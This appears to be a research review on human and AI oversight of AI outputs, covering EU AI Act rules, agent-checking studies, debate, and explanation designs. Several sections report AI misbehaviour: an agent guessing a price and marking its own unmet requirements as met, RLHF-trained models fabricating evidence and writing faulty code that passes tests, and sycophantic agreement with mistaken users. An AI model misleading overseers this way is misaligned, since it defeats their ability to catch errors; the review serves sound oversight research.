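The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so the loan officer from the earlier examples would be an overseer under the Act.

Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

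There is only weak evidence that awareness protects people, as lawmakers evidently hoped it would. Even detailed warnings about retracted information reduced its influence without eliminating it. Article 14 also refers to tools for interpreting a system's output, but does not itself require anyone to show that those tools help overseers catch errors.

Under Article 86, an applicant who is refused a loan on the basis of a high-risk system's output can ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

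The bank might build this explanation from the AI's own list of reasons. If the officer adopted that list without checking it, the applicant would receive unchecked reasons. Faithfulness also matters more to the applicant than to someone who only wants to verify an answer, because an applicant can't contest a refusal effectively without knowing what caused it.

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different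 chapter, so its original date may still stand. But it covers only decisions based on listed high-risk systems, and it is unclear how useful it will be before the rules for those systems apply.

### Checking an agent's work

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of people checking an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching websites and filling a shopping cart. The agent, Magentic-UI, shows its plan, a description of each action and a series of screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies.

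In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks such as working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task produced a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none found the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway. Many participants found the record of the agent's steps long and repetitive.

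For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, another was a text with linked evidence, and the third was a "specification" that listed the requirements an answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognized wrong answers in 9 of 23 cases with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the linked text and 15 of 23 with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

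Six participants who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process had seemed reasonable or logical. But a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out every step properly, as the estimated aquarium price shows. Another problem is narrowing, which one participant had noticed. They complained that citations force people to follow the agent's path, so that they can check the sources it used but not the ones it passed over.

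In the third study, the researchers added the specification to the full record of the agent's work and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary display and four with the redesigned one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web. The counts in the table can be worked out from the published averages.

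| | Ordinary display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers accepted (of 24) | 22 | 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after catching an error (1–7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the redesigned display, but only because participants accepted two more right answers. They caught the same number of errors with each display, and were about 40 seconds faster at catching them with the redesigned one, although the confidence interval for that difference includes zero.

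The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary display, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one. With the redesigned display, that difference disappeared. Losing this justified doubt can do harm even if people catch just as many errors, because an unsure overseer may look again. This result is also uncertain, since it rests on 11 wrongly accepted answers per display.

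The redesigned display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent reported meeting, even if the report was false. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks could have helped raise people's confidence. The ticks looked like an independent check, but anyone who relied on them was accepting the agent's own account of its work.

### Training that rewards convincing answers

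Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model to score well on those predictions. The raters are also overseers, and their mistakes become part of the training.

The acceptance rates defined earlier show how this could go wrong. Suppose a share *p* of a model's answers is right, and raters approve a share *h* of the right answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones. Then

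approval = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

If half of a model's answers are right, and raters approve 60% of the right ones (*h*) and 40% of the wrong ones (*f*), they approve 50% of its answers overall. Raising the share of right answers to 60% increases approval by only 2 points. Making the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 65% of them, increases it by 12.5 points. In general, each extra percentage point of right answers adds (*h* − *f*) points of approval, so training rewards right answers less when raters are worse at telling them from wrong ones.

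Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF teaches language models to mislead people. They trained a small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run tests.

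The table shows the change in how often people approved an output, judged one wrongly, and approved a wrong one.

| Task and training signal | Approval | Judgments that were mistaken | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, imitating judges' verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, imitating chatbot users' preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
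| Programs, passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly improved. After training, the story model argued more consistently for wrong answers and fabricated evidence that readers found more convincing. The programming model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

Other researchers cited these results as evidence about ordinary training. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), for example, calls them a "powerful, real-world demonstration" of its theory. But Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later examined the code and found serious flaws in the training. Their article in ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information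 to answer the question. The model that supplied the rewards never received the stories. Neither model could learn much about which answers were correct, so the training mainly rewarded answers that sounded correct.

The critics repeated the training on chatbot users' preferences with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. When they cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern still did not return. They did not repeat the human study or the programming experiment, in which about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short.

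In the LessWrong version of *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, Wen and colleagues reply that many companies cut long texts during training and that real raters can't check long articles either. They are right about the raters, but a developer would normally try to avoid training a model on questions the model has no way of answering.

The human error rates still show that experienced readers and programmers approve more wrong answers when the AI's training has rewarded plausibility and little else, but they are poor evidence of how often normal training has this effect. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in real products trained on users' reactions.

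Flattery is the best-known example. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes research by Sharma and colleagues in which raters tended to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

A model that learns to agree also causes a problem for an overseer who questions its reasoning. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models treat a request to reconsider as a sign that their first answer was wrong, and may agree with a person who is mistaken. The loan officer might ask whether the late payments really matter, receive a fluent explanation of why they don't, and take this as confirmation, even though the officer's own doubts helped produce the explanation.

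### One advocate or two

Some researchers hope to help overseers through debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. The idea is that each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, including ones the judge would not have found alone. Experiments usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one AI argues for an answer the experimenters assigned, which is correct half the time.

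In an influential early study, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had AI debaters argue about a story that the judges couldn't read but the debaters could quote. Human judges reached 88% accuracy after debates, compared with 60% in a baseline without them. When only one AI argued for an answer, a stronger AI made judges less accurate because they agreed with it more often.

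Two newer experiments measured people's views before and after they read the arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known developments in science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 as advocate and debater. The table shows the share of judges' answers that were correct.

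| Experiment | One advocate, before → after | Debate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

In both cases, debate helped and a single advocate did not. The larger gain, in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so its score would probably have risen even if people had guessed again. The two groups' final scores differ by about 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −6 to +24 by a rough calculation.

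Two other groups in the same experiment also read debates before discussing them. After reading, their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction, but both groups improved without having started below chance. The discussions that followed, either with other people or with two AI models, added almost nothing to accuracy.

After these debates, judges were right more often when they were more confident. Across the two groups of judges pooled for this analysis, about 61% of all answers were correct, compared with 75% of answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. An organisation would need roughly this link between confidence and accuracy to send uncertain cases for a second opinion.

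Assigning the advocate a wrong answer half the time makes debate look better than it might be in practice. A judge who always agrees with such an advocate scores 50%, but real AI systems are usually right, so always agreeing with them is hard to beat. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) therefore told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and chose questions so that its own answers were right 75% of the time.

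In the first study, 192 people each answered four hard questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, talked with an AI model and answered again. Half also read the AI's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. Their final answers were 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group was more accurate than the AI.

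The two-sided arguments did make people less deferential. Someone who started at 50% confidence in the AI's answer would have moved to about 83% without the arguments and about 74% with them. In an exploratory analysis, people who had read both arguments were also more accurate when the AI was wrong. Palod and colleagues reported a similar result for two-sided explanations. Both results suggest that opposing arguments may help an overseer in the cases that matter most, even when average accuracy barely changes.

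Participants who caught the AI's mistakes often did so using what the AI itself said, which is less reassuring. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which the AI's original answer was wrong but the participant's final answer was right. In 40 of them, the participant had drawn out a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In another 20, the AI had argued for the correct answer this time. A model that consistently defends a wrong answer would give overseers much less evidence of its mistake, and Wen and colleagues' training improved consistency, among other things.

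Overseers had far more time in the second study, in which 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read a worked answer from GPT-4 and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate. Participants were 73% accurate with the list and 74% without it, about as accurate as they would have been if they had accepted every answer without doing any research.

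Doing research also made both groups more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones, so giving overseers time and sources may not be enough for them to catch errors. Participants began their research with the AI's argument already in mind, and may have looked mainly for support for it. Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability may also explain the increased confidence, because a non-expert can search for a long time without finding anything that settles a point of contract law.

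### AI models as overseers

Some organisations now use one AI model to check another's work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations can mislead AI overseers too, but in the opposite direction from most of the human experiments.

Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations that had to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. Half the recommendations broke one requirement, and each of these came with a customer review that revealed the problem. For each recommendation, the researchers kept the reviews the same and changed only the account of how the assistant had reached its choice. This account ranged from nothing to a long list of steps with a claim that the assistant had double-checked the broken requirement.

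The models rejected over 99% of the bad recommendations whatever account they saw, but they also rejected more of the good ones as the account became more detailed. On average, they rejected 39% of the good recommendations with no account and 60% with the most detailed accounts. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for two Claude Opus models changed much less.

Part of the problem was that the reviews weren't labelled with the restaurant they described, so the models couldn't confirm the assistant's claims. Adding labels cut Qwen3-Next's false rejections under the most detailed account from 96% to 65%. But even with labels, three of the five models rejected more good recommendations as the account grew more detailed. Their stated reason was often that no review confirmed a requirement, so they were treating unproven claims as false.

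Chen, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models became more suspicious without becoming worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Their statistical measure of discrimination did stay about the same, but it is not very informative here because the models had caught nearly all the errors from the start. The simpler measure used earlier in this report, the gap between the acceptance rates for good and bad recommendations, shrank from about 60 percentage points to 40. An organisation that used these models would have seen much more sound work sent back and no real improvement in safety.

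The experiment had no human participants, and people might respond differently. The models were told to verify claims against the evidence, and reading a long account took them no effort. Human readers often skim explanations, and many supply a missing premise without noticing that it is missing. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, people wrongly rejected only two of 48 right answers, both with the ordinary display. Models and people also reacted differently to the debates that Carro and colleagues gave them. When the models judged without assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 became more accurate, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

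An explanation can lead people to reject good advice, as investors in Bauer and colleagues' study did with highly competitive borrowers. An organisation that counts every rejection as a productive override would miss this error, whether the overseer is a person or a model. It could detect the error by mixing work it knows to be sound into what overseers review and recording how often they reject that work.

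## Trials of explanations designed to keep readers reasoning

A bank could reduce overreliance by telling its loan officers to overrule the AI more often, but they would then reject more of its right answers too. Researchers who redesign explanations want readers to think enough for themselves to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Some of their designs change when the explanation appears, and others change its content.

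### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Doctors and pilots use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt hasty judgments. Designers of AI tools have adopted similar devices, usually called cognitive forcing (*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 2026).

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such devices on 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In some versions, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In others, participants first had to click a button, give their own answer, or wait 30 seconds. The idea is that people who have started to form an answer will compare it with the AI's instead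 of simply adopting the AI's.

The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient. The last row is an estimate from the other two.

| | No AI | Explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Cognitive forcing cut the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%, without a matching rise in underreliance. People found the right ingredient 19 percentage points more often when the AI was wrong, and about 5 points less often when it was right. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, overall accuracy barely changed. On the meals the AI got wrong, people without AI still did far better than any group that saw its suggestions.

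The results only partly support the paper's conclusion that the benefits went mostly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of these people who found the right ingredient from 8% to 29%, and it helped the other participants almost as much (from 9% to 26%). The groups differed more when the replacement also had to be right, but few people in either group got both right.

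These results pool the three devices, so they don't show that answering first works on its own. A newer experiment suggests that it can increase overreliance. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) returned to the task of predicting which university students will drop out. Their 298 participants judged 15 students each, with an AI that was wrong about four of them. Half saw the AI's prediction immediately and half had to answer first. The abstract reports only "no evidence" that answering first reduces overreliance, but the odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high among those who answered first, with or without an explanation. Overall agreement with the AI rose much less, so the extra agreement seems to have been mainly with its mistakes.

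Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had put time into their own answer were more open to the AI's. The AI may also have confirmed mistakes that people had already made. But everyone judged the same four difficult students, so the result may not hold for others.

There is other evidence that cognitive forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forms of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

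If a loan officer writes down a risk of 8% before seeing the AI's estimate of 30%, a colleague can at least compare that independent estimate with the officer's final one.

### Explanations that address a likely mistake

Most explanations give reasons for the AI's choice but not reasons against the option the reader had in mind. A contrastive explanation compares the AI's choice with that option. To write one, the designer has to know which option the reader had in mind, preferably without asking. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) trained a model on other people's unaided choices and used it to predict the most likely wrong answer.

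Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people such as Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The one-sided explanation lists everything in favour of pilates. In the contrastive one, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility. This explanation covers only the points on which the two exercises differ, so it is shorter and directly addresses the mistake the reader is likely to make.

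The 628 participants judged five cases alone, then 14 with an AI that was right on ten of them, then five more alone. After allowing for starting scores, people who had read contrastive explanations got 47% of the final cases right, compared with 39% for those who had read one-sided explanations and 32% for those who had no AI. The 8-point advantage over one-sided explanations is statistically significant, but it is less than half a question on a five-question test. The comparison with no AI is less reliable because the researchers excluded people with very low scores only from the groups that had AI.

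It is also unclear whether predicting the reader's mistake matters. A fourth group read explanations that compared the AI's choice with a randomly chosen exercise. They scored 41%, and the difference from 47% could be due to chance. Perhaps any comparison makes people think harder about the options.

Contrastive explanations did not reduce overreliance. People followed 58% of the AI's wrong suggestions with either kind of explanation, and their accuracy with the AI's help was about the same (56% and 58%). People can evidently learn from an AI's explanations and still follow its errors. One reason may be that when the AI was wrong, the exercise it was compared with was wrong too, so a reader who took the comparison seriously narrowed the choice to two wrong answers.

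A fifth group answered first and then read a comparison between their own answer and the AI's. They followed 59% of the wrong suggestions, so answering first did not protect them. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an argument aimed at the reader's own answer may be persuasive enough to undo the benefit of answering first.

### Questions in place of statements

An AI can also phrase its reasons as questions. The loan officer would read "If the applicant has been in this job for four months, does it follow that their income is at risk?" instead of a statement that a short time in a job makes default more likely. The officer then has to think of an answer, and might remember the better-paid contract while doing so.

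Danry and colleagues tested this idea in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023) by asking 204 people to judge whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. People who received questions recognised more of the flawed statements than people who received ordinary explanations or no feedback. But the AI was always right, so the experiment didn't test whether questions help readers catch an AI's mistakes.

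Questions can also narrow the reader's thinking to the factors they mention. In Recchia and colleagues' study of freelancers, a list of AI-written questions to investigate did not improve accuracy. Showing readers a complete solution sometimes works better than leaving part of the work to them. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw a partial solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw a complete solution.

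### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller proposed a more radical change, called evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The system need not recommend anything. It may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but the person decides which to explore and asks for the evidence for and against each. A loan officer could look up evidence that an applicant will repay and evidence that they won't. The officer would have no recommendation to defer to, whereas the two-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' experiment accompanied an answer. Miller argues that evaluative AI fits the way people make decisions, by forming a few hypotheses and testing them.

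Early trials of evaluative AI produced conflicting results about whether it works. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people estimated whether house prices were low, medium or high. Those with evaluative AI made better decisions than those who saw a recommendation or only an explanation. They overrelied on the AI less than the recommendation group and underrelied on it less than the explanation-only group.

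*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no significant improvement. Participants estimated the chance that each of four people earned more than the median income. They could click to see the evidence on either side, but used it only superficially. The task may have been more demanding, since it had 20 facts about each person instead of six and hid all the evidence until participants asked for it. With only four judgments per participant, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

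A trial with 450 people in Germany gives evaluative AI stronger support. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users report illegal content, and users must give reasons. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, 2026) built a simulated social media feed with 12 posts, two of them illegal. Participants had to find the provision of German law that each illegal post broke and explain their choice. One group worked alone. A second group saw one provision highlighted, with a short reason. The evaluative AI group saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted. Everyone with AI help got correct help on one illegal post and misleading help on the other.

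| Chose the right provision | Recommendation and reason | Evaluative AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| AI wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

When the AI was "wrong" in the evaluative version, its strongest arguments supported the wrong provision. People with evaluative AI did 28 points better in these cases and 4.7 points worse when the AI was right, a loss that could be due to chance. They had therefore not just become harder to persuade. If both differences held elsewhere, the two designs would be equally accurate when the AI was right in a share *p* of cases such that

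28.0 × (1 − *p*) = 4.7 × *p*, so *p* ≈ 0.86

Evaluative AI would do better with a less reliable system, and a plain recommendation would do better with a more reliable one.

The benefit was largest when the AI mistakenly favoured a provision close to the right one. When the AI favoured one unrelated to the post, the paper's estimates imply no advantage, probably because people could spot such errors anyway.

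It is less certain that weighing arguments caused the improvement. Many of the competing provisions had only minimal or placeholder arguments, so people may have done better mainly because nothing was highlighted. Comparisons with the group without AI could help settle this, but the paper's tests of accuracy compare only the two AI groups.

Evaluative AI also did not reliably improve the reasons that people wrote. Trained raters scored the reasons for coverage of the law, sense of proportion, depth and overall quality, and found no reliable differences among the three groups. These scores do not support the abstract's suggestion that ordinary recommendations can make users' reasons worse. The reporting form may have hidden some differences, because it made everyone mark the relevant legal elements and evidence. Everyone also had to write a reason, and that requirement helped students reject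 flawed suggestions in Tao and colleagues' study.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for effects that accuracy alone would miss. Their 290 participants read sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, some received an AI recommendation in one of three forms, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Let *H* be the share of real themes that a person accepts and *F* the share of false ones. Signal detection theory then separates discrimination (*d′*) from the threshold for saying yes (*c*):

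*d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

Here *Z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who starts accepting more themes of both kinds has lowered their threshold.

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or discrimination. All three groups that saw recommendations had lower thresholds for saying yes than people working alone, and the drop was largest (0.34) among those who also saw an explanation. Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias. But people working alone were very reluctant to say yes, with a threshold of about 1.2 where 0 is neutral, so the recommendations moved people closer to neutral. In a forensic laboratory, where a false match could convict someone, that reluctance might be worth keeping. The group that had help but no recommendation did not differ significantly in threshold from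 people working alone, but its threshold was also close to that of people who saw only a recommendation.

### Explanations that adapt to the reader's trust

People tend to reject an AI's good advice when they distrust it and accept its bad advice when they trust it a great deal. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) therefore varied the explanation with the reader's trust. Laypeople each answered 30 science questions in a row, and doctors each diagnosed 30 written cases. Each time, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

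When trust was 4 or lower, the AI added three or four sentences supporting its next answer. When trust was above 8, it added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. The abstract reports up to 38% less inappropriate reliance and up to 20% better accuracy. Each figure is the largest from several comparisons and covers only moments of low or high trust. The benefits across all cases were smaller.

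Inappropriate reliance here is the sum of underreliance and overreliance in cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. With *h* and *f* as the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, as before, the sum is

(1 − *h*) + *f* = 1 − (*h* − *f*)

The sum fell both when trust was low and when it was high, which suggests that people became better at judging the advice, not just more willing to accept or reject it.

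The same approach worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, in a test with 30 people per group. When trust was low, people rejected 44.4% of the model's right answers instead of 65.1%. When trust was high, they accepted 42.4% of its wrong answers instead of 56.4%.

Showing the same kind of explanation every time was less useful. Always showing supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. Always showing warnings also helped less, and when the AI was overconfident, it left highly trusting people worse off than showing no warnings. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people stop examining warnings that appear every time.

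Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down, since anyone who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before answering. In a separate experiment, a 10-second pause after the AI's answer, with no explanation, reduced overreliance when people's trust was high. The comparisons may also be uneven, because an explanation can change later trust, so the low-trust moments in the two groups may have involved different people or cases. The groups were also small, with 20 doctors or 30 laypeople each.

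The method would be hard to use outside an experiment, since a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. The researchers tried five ways of estimating trust from earlier answers and outcomes, but none reliably detected low or high trust, so a product would have to keep asking users how much they trust it. A company could also misuse their answers, for example by giving one-sided arguments to anyone who seemed doubtful to keep them as customers. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using the method to manipulate people.

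### Rewriting justifications so that errors show

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose measuring "error verifiability", the degree to which a justification lets a reader judge whether the answer is right. They first collect verdicts on the answers alone, then on the answers with their justifications. They sort the answers into four groups and calculate the share of correct verdicts in each group when the justification is visible.

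| | Verdict without justification was correct | Verdict without justification was mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer is right | *a* | *b* |
| AI's answer is wrong | *c* | *d* |

The score is the plain average:

*v* = ¼ (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*)

A reader who accepts everything gets 1 for *a* and *b* and 0 for *c* and *d*, and so scores 0.5 however accurate the AI is. A reader who rejects everything also scores 0.5. A justification therefore can't get a high score just by being persuasive or by making readers suspicious.

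A skilled reader could score 0.8 by solving each problem again, with no help from the justification. Comparing two versions of the same justification is more informative than the score alone, because the readers and the answers stay the same.

The researchers made such comparisons with answers from three small open models, using three AI models as the readers. They first changed only the style, making the text more professional, more structured or simpler. All three changes lowered the score for every model on primary-school mathematics, by up to 0.08. The effects on harder mathematics were small and mixed. Adding expressions of doubt to the answers in which a model was least confident also had little effect, usually less than 0.02.

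Two rewrites that added information worked better. In "reflect-and-rephrase", a model compares the answer with several other attempts at the same problem, then rewrites the justification to point out where they differ. This raised the score on both sets of mathematics problems by 0.02 to 0.08, mostly by exposing wrong answers. It did not reliably help with factual questions, perhaps because a model can repeat the same false claim across several attempts. For those questions, the researchers used "oracle-rephrase", in which a stronger model checks each claim and the rewritten text marks the doubtful ones. This raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09.

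Someone with access to a stronger model could ask it the question directly, so Oracle-rephrase is more useful as evidence that readers need new information than as a product. An organisation might get the same benefit by checking claims against a trusted database. Kim and colleagues found that clickable sources reduced overreliance, which also suggests that readers need new information.

More capable models did not produce justifications that were easier to check. In one model, training on preferences lowered the share of errors that the AI readers caught from 72% to 60%, among wrong answers they had previously accepted. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this training makes wrong answers sound more convincing, as critics of human feedback have feared. But the errors that remain after a model improves may also be on harder problems, which could explain the drop.

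Humans played only a small part in the study. Nineteen students judged some of the original mathematics answers, and their verdicts agreed moderately with those of the AI readers. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw its justification. They did not judge the rewritten versions, so it is still unknown whether those would help people.

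### Time, effort and preference

Most of these designs ask more of the reader than an ordinary explanation does.

| Design | Cost in the trials |
|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | Up to 30 seconds' wait per meal; rated more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5) |
| Answering first | About 10 seconds more per student |
| Contrastive explanation | No clear change in mental effort |
| Evaluative AI, illegal posts | About 32 seconds more per post when the AI was right |
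| Evidence without a recommendation, word puzzles | About 20 seconds more per puzzle than with a recommendation alone |
| Trust-adaptive explanation | 15 seconds' wait for supporting reasons; a trust rating after every answer |

The rewrites Zhu and colleagues tested need no extra steps from the reader, but someone has to pay for the additional model answers or fact-checking.

The timing of contrastive explanations affected how free and competent people felt. Those who read the comparison before deciding felt freer to choose than people who read one-sided explanations. Those who answered first and then read why the AI's choice was better felt less competent and less free than those who read the comparison beforehand. Buçinca and colleagues had expected this, because people can feel micromanaged when an AI criticises every answer.

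Users' preferences are a poor guide to which design works. In *To Trust or to Think*, people handled the AI's mistakes best with the versions they liked and trusted least. In the exercise experiment, how competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned. A company that chose its design by user ratings could easily drop the one that helped users most.

To spare readers effort, several of the researchers suggest using the demanding designs only when the AI is unsure. That would work only if the AI were less confident when it was wrong. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, adding doubt only to a model's least confident answers was no better than adding it to all of them. A bank that followed the researchers' advice could therefore give its officers a plain recommendation in some cases where the AI was confident but wrong.
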